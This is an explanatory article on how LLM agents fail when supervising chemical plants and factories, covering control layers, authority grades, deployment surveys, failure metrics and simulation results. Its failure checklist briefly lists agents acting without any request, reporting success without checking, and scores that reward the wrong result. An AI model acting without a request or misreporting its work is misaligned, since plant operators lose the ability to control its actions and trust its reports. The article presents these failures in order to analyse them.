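# How AI agents fail in factories and physical processes, and how their errors spread through connected equipment

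## What an agent controls in a plant

An AI agent in an industrial plant is software that reads the state of the plant, decides what to do and acts through tools or commands. In 2026, agents are usually built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating model behind chatbots. Companies and researchers are trying out agents to diagnose faults, set targets for automatic controllers, route material between machines and control robots. The equipment and software that monitor and control a physical process are called operational technology. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, provides guidance specifically for AI in these systems. It covers machine learning, LLMs and agents because they raise harder safety and security questions than the statistical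 models plants have used for years.

Much of a plant is already automated. Controllers hold temperatures and levels steady, and protective logic shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit. Neither decides what to do when something breaks. If a pump fails, an operator has to read the alarms, work out which pump it was and start the spare before the protective logic stops production. Most LLM agents for process plants are meant to do this job. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant to study it. With no agent running, 18 of their 20 fault scenarios ended in a production shutdown.

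### One tank and its valve

One vessel from that simulated plant, the reflux drum, is enough to explain the layers. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and separates the two in a distillation column. Vapour leaves the top of the column, condenses and collects in the drum. Liquid flows out of the drum in two streams: 80.0 kmol/h returns to the column and 73.2 kmol/h leaves as product. A kilomole (kmol) is an amount of substance, and the drum's content in kmol can stand for its level. The level stays constant as long as 153.2 kmol/h, the sum of the two outflows, enters the drum.

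Regulatory control, the automatic loops that hold measured values steady from moment to moment, keeps it there by varying the product outflow, in effect by opening and closing a valve. In a factory this logic often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs one fixed program and writes its outputs, over and over. The program compares the measured level with the set point, which is the target value, and computes

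outflow = b + K·e + I, where e = set point − measured level.

Here b is the normal outflow, K is how strongly the program responds to an error, and I is a running total built from past errors. The program treats a gap of 0.30 kmol or less as zero. For this loop K is −12, so a level 2 kmol too high (e = −2) adds 24 units to the requested outflow at once, and I adds more for as long as the gap lasts. The program repeats the calculation every minute.

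The alarms sit above the loop. A high alarm with threshold L comes on when the level reaches L. To prevent flickering, it clears only when the level falls below L minus a margin. Acknowledging an alarm has no effect on the drum.

An interlock is independent protective logic that forces equipment to a safer state when a measurement crosses a limit. The drum's high interlock acts at 45.37 kmol and stops the feed, the reactor's heating and outlet, and the column's steam. The low interlock acts at 10.59 kmol and stops all of these and both flows out of the drum. Either one causes a plant stop (also called a trip) and latches, staying active until the level has returned past a reset limit and someone resets it. The simulated interlocks use the true level, whatever the controller's sensor shows, but real ones depend on instruments, which can also fail.

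If the product pump fails and the other flows stay the same, the drum level climbs by 1.22 kmol a minute because the controller cannot increase the outflow. An agent may place this loop's set point anywhere from 16 to 40 kmol. The level takes about 14 minutes to reach the high interlock from 28 kmol, the middle of that range, but only a little over 4 minutes from 40 kmol. An agent that had raised the set point from 28 to 40 kmol before the failure would therefore have cut the reaction time by about ten minutes, with a command that every layer accepted. Vyas and Mercangöz warn in general terms that the limits restrict what an agent may request but do not guarantee that the process stays within safe bounds afterwards.

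### From the agent's text to the machine

To start the standby pump in place of the failed one, the agent first issues a command as text. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes how such commands reach the machines in a simulated factory modelled on a demonstration lab. The LLM receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a form for its inputs, and picks one. A small server then turns the choice into a method call on the machine. The server communicates with the LLM through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and with the machine through OPC UA, a common communication standard for industrial equipment. Only the server has the machine's address. Another program removes tools that make no physical sense at that moment, so the LLM cannot call for an inspection before a workpiece is in the inspection station.

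An agent sends a supervisory request, which can take one of two routes. A new set point goes to the regulatory controller, which works out the valve movement. A pump start goes directly to the equipment. The protective layer then applies any active interlock and overrides whatever conflicts with it. The agents in *OperAItor* cannot alter trip limits or bypass these overrides. Government guidance also urges caution about putting LLMs first in safety decisions, as Marcus Fowler, who heads the security company Darktrace Federal, noted in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

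The last stage is the valve or motor, which may not move as commanded. One fault in the simulation limits the reactor's gas vent to 20% opening, so the gas stays in even though the interlock correctly commands the vent fully open. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore keep four values separate for every input to the plant: the value the regulatory controller requested, the value the supervisory layer produced from that request, the value the protective layer passed on, and the value the equipment delivered. Anyone analysing a bad outcome in a real plant needs the same four, because the first and last alone make it hard to distinguish a wrong decision, an interlock working as intended and a stuck valve.

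### The agent's cycle

An agent works in a loop of observing, diagnosing, planning, acting and verifying.

To observe a plant, an agent needs the controllers' outputs as well as the measured values. When Vyas and Mercangöz warmed the cooling water by 3 K, the column's pressure barely changed, moving by at most 0.011 bar, because the controller compensated by opening the cooling valve from about 60% to 69%. Their monitoring step therefore takes in the outputs of the eight controllers alongside 34 measurements and compares the whole pattern with normal operation.

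To diagnose a fault, the agent has to work out the cause from the symptoms, and several alarms may all come from one broken pump. To plan a response, it looks up how the equipment is connected, which constraints apply and what remedies exist. It then writes a structured action, which must pass a check before it is sent.

To verify that a command worked, an agent has to check the plant again, because the equipment's reply is poor evidence. In a silent fault, the equipment reports success although the physical effect is missing or wrong. For example, a pump may report that it has started while the level in the drum it should be draining does not fall.

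### Grades of authority

How much harm a wrong decision can do depends on what the agent may do without asking. Four grades cover most designs.

| Grade | The agent's part when the product pump fails | What can still stop a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Names the failed pump and suggests the spare | The operator, who carries out every step |
| Act after approval | Prepares the start command and sends it once the operator agrees | The operator, if he or she reads it |
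| Change set points within limits | Cuts the plant's feed rate alone; cannot start the spare | The limits, and then the interlocks |
| Command equipment directly | Starts the spare, or closes a valve, alone | Any check before dispatch, and then the interlocks |

Real systems fit more than one row of the table. The *OperAItor* agents may change set points and production rate and start standby pumps, but they cannot choose a valve's position. The agent in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) issues valve commands such as "valve in0 - close", but only to a simulated plant. Each action is first tried on a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant to predict what an action would do.

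An agent's authority in a plant is separate from its ability. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts industrial agents into five capability levels, from assistants that fetch documents to agents that improve themselves. A plant could limit a very capable agent to giving advice or let a weak one control the valves, and the second case is more urgent for an analyst.

The grade can also vary by decision. In *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, Panigrahi (2026) proposes three zones: the agent proceeds alone on routine low-risk actions, pauses for a quick confirmation on moderately risky or unfamiliar ones, and hands the rest to a person before anything happens. Panigrahi is an executive of a company that sells software to manufacturers, and the article relies more on argument than on measurement. Panigrahi also argues that operators who must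 approve every reorder and minor deviation start approving by reflex. This matters for the table because an agent that acts "after approval" then in effect commands equipment directly, even though its permissions haven't changed.

All of this concerns an LLM used as a supervisor, which works in text and on a scale of seconds to minutes. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes how software combines an objective, a description of the current situation and standing instructions into one text, the LLM answers with another text, and software converts that answer into commands. A learned controller instead replaces the formula for the drum with a neural network that outputs a valve position at every step and usually leaves no written reasoning to inspect. A robot policy turns camera images and joint readings into movement.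 An LLM supervisor may well sit above either of them, and a bad outcome could then come from the supervisor or from the system below it.

### Why a wrong decision differs from a software error

A programmer who finds a bad change can often restore the previous version and run the program again. A plant rarely allows this.

An agent's changes to a plant take time to have their full effect. After a change of set point, the eight loops in the simulated plant needed between 8 and 33 minutes to settle, with reactor pressure the slowest. An agent that checks the pressure after five minutes will find that it hasn't settled and may change the set point again when one change was enough. The plant takes in about 6 tonnes of isopropanol an hour, so ten minutes under a wrong decision uses about a tonne of feed. Restoring the old set point does not correct product that has already left the plant, and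 a plant that has been stopped must go through a restart.

The process also keeps changing while the agent decides. With the drum at 40 kmol and the product pump down, an agent that takes three minutes to answer uses up most of the available time. Vyas and Mercangöz state that they froze the simulated clock during each decision in *OperAItor*'s published comparison, so their results can show whether an agent chose well but not whether it would have chosen in time.

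### How far deployment has gone

Widely cited figures on industrial agents have been misreported. Panigrahi writes that roughly three-quarters of manufacturers intend to deploy agents within two years, while about one in five has a model reliable enough to run unsupervised. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, writes that one in five companies has "an equipped model". Both cite Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which contains neither claim. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in August and September 2025, across six industry groups that include banks and governments. Of these, 23% said their company used agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to within two years. The one-in-five figure comes from the 21% who said their company had a mature model *for governance* of agents, meaning rules and oversight, and the word "model" seems to have caused the misreading.

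McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, which had 1,719 responses, gives a better number for factories. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of large organisations are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while smaller ones have stayed at 22%. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, IDM's summary of the same survey, reports that 12% of respondents are scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest share of any function. The rate among manufacturers is probably higher, because the 3% is a share of all respondents, many of whose employers presumably don't manufacture anything. The figure also doesn't show what the agents are allowed to do.

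Surveys that cover only manufacturers don't measure the use of agents. The Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* of 2026 found 76% using vision systems and 66% using machine learning. In Rockwell Automation's *State of Smart Manufacturing Report*, an equipment vendor's survey of 1,560 decision-makers, 59% actively used "smart manufacturing" technology and 18% were piloting it. The data on unsupervised use are mostly expectations. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expect most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with humans overseeing them. None of these surveys reports the share of plants where an agent changes set points or moves equipment without approval. TechTarget, an industry publisher, says agents are currently used more for coordination than for control: they find the right technician, check stock and route work orders.

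*From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026), Intel's own account of a deployment in its facilities, describes agents for the systems that keep a chip factory running, such as ultrapure water, chillers and exhaust. One agent detects an anomaly, others form hypotheses and gather maintenance history, and a planner proposes a remedy. After a person reviews the proposal, an action agent creates the work order or sends the command. The design lets agents tune set points and operate valves through the plant's supervisory control software.

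Intel's reported results predate that design and come from prediction and analytics. Anomaly detection in the water system is 30% faster, and forecasts of water-purity problems reach 90 days ahead instead of 30. Intel dates the integration of the agents themselves from 2026 onward and "lights-out" operation to 2029–2030. Bradley and colleagues are also unclear about the agents' authority. One passage requires human review before any operational action, and the next requires approval only for high-risk actions, such as chemical or electrical ones. Whether an agent may change a chilled-water set point on its own depends on which passage applies, and the paper does not report how many set-point changes agents have made.

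## Deciding what counts as a failure

An analyst has to judge an agent's decision separately from what happened afterwards. Plants usually judge equipment by how much of the time it can run. Judging an agent the same way would mean counting a right decision as a failure if it stopped production, and overlooking wrong decisions that left the plant running.

### Availability and equipment effectiveness

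Availability is the share of scheduled time in which equipment is able to run. For a machine that breaks down now and then, the long-run figure is

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR),

where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A machine that runs for 200 hours between failures and takes 2 hours to repair has an availability of 200/202, or 99%.

The formula leaves out what the machine makes while it runs. Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE), a common measure in manufacturing, adds this:

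OEE = availability × performance × quality.

Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) combines availability, performance (the actual production rate divided by the rated rate) and quality (the share of parts that are good). Availability in OEE usually means running time divided by planned production time, so a precautionary stop lowers it even if nothing has broken. The same stop may not affect availability calculated from mean time between failures (MTBF) and repair time, because nothing failed or was repaired. Comparing an agent's availability across two plants therefore requires knowing which definition each plant uses.

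Suppose an agent manages a machining line that makes 1,000 parts an hour. It sets the wrong tool offset, the correction a cutting machine applies for the length and wear of its tool. Inspection finds the error 4 hours later. By then 4,000 parts are suspect, but the line's availability is unchanged because it kept running.

Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) does fall if the parts are bad. The line makes 200,000 parts over 200 running hours, so scrapping all 4,000 made with the wrong offset puts quality at 98% and lowers OEE from 99% to 97%. The wrong offset then loses twice as many parts as a typical breakdown, which loses 2,000.

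Suppose the agent had doubted the offset and stopped the line for half an hour so that someone could measure a part. The stop would have reduced output by 500 parts and lowered availability to 98.8%. A manager who compared the two decisions by availability would prefer the one that led to 4,000 bad parts.

### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

The tool offset is an invented case, but an experiment at RISE, a Swedish research institute, produced something similar with actual AI models. According to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, the agents' job was to monitor a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill and diagnose faults, and they could request actions within preset limits. A humidity sensor gradually became inaccurate. None of the models identified the fault, and the wood was damaged without any alarm going off.

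The magazine doesn't explain why no alarm went off, but ordinary feedback control could be the reason. A humidity controller adjusts the air to keep the sensor's reading near its target. When the sensor drifts, the controller changes the real humidity while the reading stays normal, so an alarm on the same sensor would get no abnormal reading. If the sensor reads too high, for example, the controller dries the air too much, and timber that dries too fast can crack.

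Whether the agents made a wrong decision depends on what else they could measure. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told Elektroniktidningen that an agent is exactly as good as what its tools let it see. If the drifting sensor was their only measure of humidity and every other reading was consistent with it, no agent could have found the fault, and the remedy is a second sensor. If the wood's moisture or the kiln's energy use also changed, the agents overlooked evidence.

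Checking a sensor against other measurements can expose a fault, at least when the error is sudden. In one test on a simulated acetone plant, Vyas and Mercangöz made a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. Their statistical monitor confirmed a fault within a minute because the reading no longer fitted the other measurements. A slow drift is harder to detect because each reading differs only slightly from the last.

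The kiln result is weak evidence about AI models in general. Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs or the size of the drift, so "none of them" could mean two models with one run each. It also doesn't report how a human operator or a simple statistical monitor did on the same data.

The work is part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the project's entry from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, lists SEK 11.82 million in funding from April 2026 to April 2029. The plan includes AI close to the process and pilots in production, so evidence from working sites may follow.

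### Right and wrong decisions, running and stopped plants

Separating the decision from the state of the plant gives four combinations. The examples in the top row and the bottom right cell come from the simulated acetone plant.

| | Plant keeps running | Plant stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Right decision** | A pump fails and the agent starts the spare | The condenser loses most of its cooling, no tested action can save production, and the agent escalates |
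| **Wrong decision** | The agent sets a wrong tool offset and the line makes scrap | A drum is leaking and the agent lowers its level set point, so it empties sooner |

Uptime gives the expected answer in the top left and bottom right cells. It gives the wrong one in the other two.

Vyas and Mercangöz found four scenarios that belong in the top right cell, even though agents are there to prevent stops. In all four, the condenser that feeds the reflux drum falls to a fifth of its normal cooling effectiveness. One scenario has only this fault. In the other three, the reflux pump, which returns liquid to the column, also fails. One of those three also has a misreading pressure sensor, and another has a leaking drum.

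A rough calculation shows why the agent can do so little. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully brings the condenser back to only about a third of its normal duty (0.2 × 100/60). About 51 kmol/h of liquid then reaches the drum instead of 153.2, while the column normally takes 80 kmol/h back as reflux. The drum therefore drains even if the plant withdraws no product, and the vapour that doesn't condense raises the column's pressure. With no agent acting, the plant tripped between 9 and 13 minutes after the cooling failed.

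To find out whether any action would have helped, Vyas and Mercangöz used an oracle policy, a reference procedure that compares the predicted results of the candidate actions and picks the one with the largest safety margin. The candidates were:

- starting a standby pump
- changing the feed rate
- venting the reactor
- turning on emergency cooling
- changing the set point for the column's top or bottom temperature

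None of these, taken alone, kept the plant within its limits in the four scenarios, so the oracle escalated.

Something else might still have kept the plant running. Vyas and Mercangöz say they did not rule out combinations of actions, extra equipment or a different design of the protection. The agents in their main experiment could send up to three commands at once and change other set points, such as the drum's level, so they had options the oracle never tried. Escalation was the right answer among the tested actions, but anyone who later found a working combination would have to move these cases to a different cell.

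The main experiment had no way to credit an agent for getting this right. Agents could choose to take no action, but they had no command for calling a person. An agent that correctly concluded it could do nothing would therefore get the same plant stop and $20,000 charge as one that never noticed the fault. The best agents in the study had five stops in 20 scenarios, an apparent failure rate of 25%. If those five include the four cooling cases, a better single action could have prevented at most one of the stops.

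### What a count of stops leaves out

Availability doesn't measure how close a plant came to stopping. Two of the 20 scenarios never stopped the plant, even with no agent running, but both activated an interlock. In one, a heater stuck on high drove the reactor to the temperature at which protective logic cuts the heating and turns on emergency cooling. An engineer responsible for that interlock would want to know how often it has to act, because it could fail each time.

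Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on how long it is observed. Vyas and Mercangöz end each run at least an hour after the last fault is gone. In one scenario, where a gas vent gradually fails, two agents kept the plant running past the point where it would have stopped without them, but their interventions unbalanced the column and the plant later stopped. One of those stops came at about 246 minutes, and the published formula puts the end of that run at about 248. If the run had been five minutes shorter, the same decisions would have counted as a success.

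"Stop" can also cover events unrelated to the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz count a run as stopped if the simulation's equations fail to solve, but they record the cause separately. Anyone using a stop count from a simulation needs that breakdown.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers had reached a similar view of failure long before LLM agents existed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the components interact in ways the designers didn't foresee.

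One of her examples is an accident at a chemical reactor in England, which the safety specialist Trevor Kletz described in the 1980s. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As programmed, it held the water flow where it was, which was still low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents went into the atmosphere.

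An MTBF calculation would not count this accident, because neither the computer nor the valve had failed. The accident also shows that holding everything steady is a decision with consequences. Doing nothing and calling someone, which many designers would choose as an agent's safe default, is safe only if the process can wait for that person to arrive.

Carmakers have a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards caused by an incomplete specification, or by a function that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a driver-assistance camera that can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a broken circuit in the camera. A Cruise robotaxi made a harmful manoeuvre without a broken part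 in San Francisco in 2023, when it struck a pedestrian and then pulled over with her underneath.

ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so a plant can borrow its distinction between malfunctions and insufficiencies but can't claim compliance by doing so. The wrong tool offset fits the second category well, since the machine cut exactly where the agent had set it to cut. The kiln case involved both, because the sensor malfunctioned and the agents, which otherwise worked, couldn't detect the fault. If the investigation stopped at the faulty sensor, the plant would replace it and leave the agents unchanged.

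### The case for sticking with uptime

OEE includes quality, so a plant that tracks it is better off than one that tracks availability alone. But OEE reflects bad output only after inspection, which took four hours in the example, and it includes only the defects that inspection finds.

Because OEE is a product of three numbers, a gain in one can also hide a loss in another. Suppose an agent speeds up a line so that performance rises from 90% to 93%, but the extra speed ruins 2% of the parts. With availability unchanged, performance times quality rises from 0.900 to 0.911, so OEE improves even though the line now makes scrap that it didn't make before. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the scrap costs and where the bad parts end up.

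Some wrong decisions also do no harm at the time. For example, raising the reflux drum's level set point to its maximum leaves OEE unchanged unless a pump then fails.

Another reply is that stops cost money. In the acetone plant study, they account for about 90% of the loss without an agent, but that share depends on an assumed charge per stop. The loss was $399,080 over the 20 scenarios, of which $360,000 came from the 18 stops. Vyas and Mercangöz set the charge at $20,000 per stop, $5,000 for shutting down and $15,000 for restarting, and they describe their prices as illustrative. Ranking agents by dollars saved in this study is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by stops avoided.

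On the same assumptions, the plant makes about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour, which sells for $1,300 a tonne, and product below the purity limit earns nothing. An hour of impure product therefore loses about $5,200 in revenue, and four hours cost about as much as the charge for a stop. In a real plant, either a stop or bad product could be worse. Stops are very costly if a furnace takes days to reheat, but a bad batch of medicine that patients have already received is far worse than an idle line. The analyst should get these figures from the plant before deciding how much weight to give uptime.

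Broader outcome measures help, but they don't solve the problem. *AI-system kan göra industrin mer effektiv och hållbar*, an article in the Swedish trade publication Miljö & Utveckling, describes a system from Örebro University that combines robots, digital twins and software agents for scheduling, maintenance and energy use. In tests on robotic assembly cells, energy use fell by 28%, production time by about 24%, faults by more than 65% and stoppages by more than half. These figures describe the whole system, so they can't show whether the agents' decisions produced the gains or whether some of the remaining stoppages were correct decisions by the agents.

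There is also too little outcome data to judge an agent quickly. A machine that averages 200 hours between failures breaks down three or four times in a month of continuous running, so a single chance event can noticeably change the month's availability. An agent that makes one decision an hour makes about 700 in the same month, and an analyst can examine any of them. Simulated comparisons can also have too little data. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, checking method and scenario once, so a difference of one stop between two agents may be due to chance.

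The hardest objection to judging an agent by outcomes is that a good decision can end badly. Suppose the product pump fails and the agent starts the spare, which the maintenance records list as healthy. The spare has seized, and the plant trips 14 minutes later. The choice was right given everything the agent could have known. Counting every bad outcome as a bad decision leads to corrections such as retraining the agent to hesitate over spare pumps, which would make the next failure worse.

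Always excusing an agent that had poor evidence also causes problems. Its supplier can then explain away almost anything, and the wood in the kiln is ruined whether or not the agent could have detected the problem. It makes sense to record both whether the choice was wrong given the plant's true state and whether it was wrong given the evidence. A choice that was wrong only given the true state usually points to missing sensors or bad records, while one that was also wrong given the evidence means the agent itself needs work.

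### A rule for judging a decision

A workable rule is to count a decision as the agent's failure if the agent had another option with a clearly better predicted result, based on the evidence it had or could have obtained in time. Doing nothing is always one of the options.

The evidence includes checks the agent could have made but didn't. With the tool offset, measuring one part would have answered the question in minutes, so it is a weak defence to say that the agent had no sign of a problem. Evidence often leaves more than one possible cause. When Vyas and Mercangöz tested three ways of diagnosing their 20 scenarios, all three always included a true fault in their top three guesses, but they ranked a true fault first in only 14, 15 and 18 scenarios. When several causes are likely, a good decision is an action that works acceptably under each of them, or a quick test that tells them apart.

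An agent's options are the actions its permissions allowed at the time. An agent that may only change set points can't be at fault for leaving a spare pump off, and an agent with no way to escalate can't be at fault for not escalating, but the people who set those limits might be. The analyst should therefore list the options, including escalation if the design provides for it, before judging the agent's choice.

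The baseline is the predicted result of doing nothing, which is easy to get wrong in hindsight. In the leaking-drum case, the plant stopped after about 23 minutes with an agent and would have stopped after about 46 without one. An investigator who didn't know the second figure would probably blame the leak for the whole loss. The prediction also has to cover a long enough period. In three of the simulated scenarios, the plant stopped nearly three hours after the first fault, so a 30-minute forecast would have missed the stop.

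The record should still include uptime, along with scrap, equipment damage and the number of times an interlock acted. The analyst should enter those outcomes separately and, where possible, judge the decision before looking at them. A reviewer who already knows the plant tripped will find it hard to accept that starting the spare pump was right.

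## Listing the ways an agent's decisions go wrong

An analyst who can judge a single decision still needs to know which mistakes to look for. The checklist follows the agent's cycle of observing, diagnosing, planning, acting and verifying, because each step fails in a different way and leaves different evidence in the record. The last three rows cover problems that involve a whole run, several agents or the goal.

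| Step | What goes wrong | Sign in the record | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The agent has a wrong picture of the plant | The same command repeats while the measurement stays put | Simulated factory |
| Diagnose | The agent infers the wrong cause from the symptoms | The remedy doesn't move the reading it should move | Simulated chemical plant |
| Plan | The agent has the facts and picks a harmful action | The command pushes a quantity towards its nearest limit | Simulated chemical plant |
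| Plan | The agent does nothing, or doesn't ask | An alarm is active, a remedy is available and no command follows | Simulated chemical plant, maintenance tasks |
| Act | The agent does something nobody asked for | A command has no request or diagnosis behind it | Laboratory microscope |
| Verify | The agent reports success without checking | No independent measurement follows the command | Maintenance tasks |
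| Whole run | An early error carries through later steps | A later step uses a value that no instrument supplied | Maintenance tasks, simulated factory |
| Several agents | Agents undo each other's changes | One set point moves back and forth | Reasoning about the controls |
| Objective | The score rewards the wrong result | The score improves while scrap or interlock activations increase | Software competition |

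One bad run often fits several rows. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault, for example, will usually choose the wrong remedy too. The analyst should record every row that fits and correct the earliest one first, since a better planner won't help an agent that has misdiagnosed the fault.

Most of the models in these studies were small or dated from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. The kinds of failure are more useful, because they depend partly on how plants and instruments work.

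### Misreading the state of the plant

In the RISE timber kiln, a drifting humidity sensor gave the agents incorrect readings. Equipment can also mislead an agent by reporting that an action succeeded when nothing has moved. Köhle and colleagues, at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, built faults of this kind into their simulated factory.

The factory has six stations around a hexagonal conveyor. One supplies empty plates, two insert wooden blocks, and the other three inspect, recycle and deliver. An order is a plate with up to five blocks on it. If a plate fails inspection, the recycling station removes the blocks and assembly starts again.

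The study compared three arrangements of agents:

- **Orchestrator:** the agent that runs the conveyor directs six specialists, one for each station.
- **Peer-to-peer:** the six station agents send each other messages, and each moves plates along its own edge of the conveyor.
- **Monolithic:** a single agent controls everything.

All three arrangements used the same model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, on a local workstation. Each arrangement attempted nine challenges ten times, for a total of 270 runs.

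| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: single orders, including an empty block magazine and one defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6: two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7: every block at the first assembly station is defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8: the first assembly station reports insertions but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9: one conveyor segment reports moves but the plate stays where it is | 100% | 50% | 40% |

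In the conveyor challenge, the segment leading clockwise to the first assembly station is broken. The agent has to notice that the plate hasn't moved, despite the success message, and send it counterclockwise instead. The orchestrator did this in all ten runs, which Köhle and colleagues attribute to its narrower job of routing plates and coordinating the specialists. The monolithic agent also had to handle assembly, inspection and delivery, and it retried many times in a row. In the peer-to-peer arrangement, several agents had to pass information about the fault to one another, and none of them could replan the whole route.

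These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them separately. Ten runs is also a small sample. The difference between 50% and 40% is one run, and an agent with a true success rate of 75% would succeed every time in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs.

The defective-parts challenge reversed the order. The equipment's reports were accurate here, as the blocks were defective and inspection rejected them each time. The agent had to notice the repeated rejections and switch to the second assembly station, which held good blocks of the same types. The monolithic agent did this in every run. One of its reasoning traces raised the possibility that the first station was producing defective blocks and included the option of trying the other.

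The orchestrator managed it in two of ten runs. In the other eight, it alternated between assembly and inspection until it timed out and never identified the need to switch. Even the successful runs took 258 to 292 tool calls, though 18 would have been enough had the defect been known at the start. Köhle and colleagues report that the failing runs averaged 1,050 seconds and about 2 million tokens (the units in which models process text), although they say elsewhere that their averages cover only successful runs. They put the computing cost of such a loop at about $0.26, but in a real factory the blocks and the lost production would cost far more.

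This reversal doesn't show in the average solve rates, which are 87% for the orchestrator and 93% for each of the other two. Those averages also include six challenges without a hidden fault. Over the last three challenges alone, the rates fall to 63%, 80% and 80%. An analyst who expects silent faults should ask for the rates on those three challenges, broken down by fault.

Köhle and colleagues also tested how much the agent depends on current information about the factory. Before each call to the model, their software normally adds a summary of where the plates are, which belts are occupied, how many blocks remain and what inspection found. When they removed this summary from the monolithic agent, it had to work out the state from its own past commands, and its overall solve rate fell from 93% to 88%. The rate fell from 40% to 20% on the conveyor fault and from 100% to 90% on challenges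 7 and 8.

Those three drops amount to four runs out of 90, so chance may explain part of the effect. The direction makes sense, though, because an agent that reconstructs the state from its commands will assume the plate is wherever the last success message indicated. When something later contradicts this, the agent can't tell whether the conveyor is broken or its own record is wrong.

The summary came from events that the simulation published. A real plant would have to build it from sensor readings, and sensors can drift or fail, so the benefit there could be smaller. An agent might do worse with a wrong summary than with none.

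A misreading usually shows up as repetition. The agent keeps sending the same command and getting the same success message, while an independent measurement doesn't change. In the defective-parts loop, the measurement does respond, but it keeps giving the same bad result. Counting near-identical attempts on one workpiece would reveal both.

### Inferring the wrong cause

An agent can have every reading and still get the cause wrong. Vyas and Mercangöz compared three diagnosers on their acetone plant, all working from the evidence available when the statistical monitor first confirmed a fault. A rule-based program that matched symptoms against a catalogue of faults ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano did so in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18.

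The scoring was generous because, in the ten scenarios with more than one fault, ranking any one of those faults first counted as correct. The diagnosers also chose from a catalogue that included the true faults, whereas a real plant can develop a fault that nobody has listed.

Many of the errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted gas vent and a pressure sensor that reads too low. The reactor produces hydrogen, and a controller holds the pressure at 3.0 bar by opening or closing the vent. If the vent can open only a fifth of the way, hydrogen builds up and the pressure rises.

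A sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low has much the same effect. When the true pressure is 3.0 bar, the controller receives a reading of 1.8 bar and starts closing the vent, so hydrogen again builds up. The controller would stop correcting only when the reading returned to 3.0 bar. The true pressure would then be 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which the first pressure interlock acts.

In both cases too little gas leaves the reactor and the true pressure rises. With no agent and the fault left in place, both faults raised the level in the reboiler, the vessel at the base of the column, until the plant stopped. This took about 168 minutes for the vent fault and 188 for the sensor fault.

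The two faults differ in the pressure reading and the controller's command to the valve. With a restricted vent, the reading is high and the command is to open the valve wide, while with the faulty sensor, the reading is low at first and the command is to nearly close it. The monitor can obscure this difference because it ranks measurements by scores based on squared deviations. A high score for reactor pressure shows that the reading is abnormal, but not whether it is too high or too low. The language models could have worked that out from the trends, which they also received.

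Timing can also help, unless the sensor drifts slowly. The monitor confirmed the sudden sensor fault within a minute but took 8.5 minutes to confirm the fault in the vent, which lost its capacity gradually over ten minutes.

A faulty sensor and a restricted vent need different remedies. If the sensor is faulty, lowering the pressure target to 2.5 bar, the lowest an agent may set, should bring the true pressure to about 3.7 bar, which is below the first interlock. If the vent is restricted, the same command does almost nothing because the valve is already as open as it can get. Raising the target because the reading looks low would be the worst choice with a faulty sensor.

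A misdiagnosis tends to become apparent when a remedy fails to change the reading it should have changed. It can also become apparent earlier, in the agent's list of possible causes. Vyas and Mercangöz required their LLM diagnoser to name evidence against each cause and checks that an operator could make to tell the causes apart. An investigator can see whether anyone made those checks before the agent acted.

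### Choosing a harmful action with the right information

Vyas and Mercangöz tested whether more information would improve an agent's choices in six scenarios where GPT-5 nano had already failed. They added descriptions of the control loops, an operating manual and explanations of how the process responds, in different combinations, and ran repeated trials with both GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini.

None of the additions helped consistently. Some conditions gave the model access to a knowledge graph, a database of how the plant's equipment, faults and remedies are connected. In those conditions, between zero and four of 12 runs avoided a plant stop. Without the graph, none of eight runs did.

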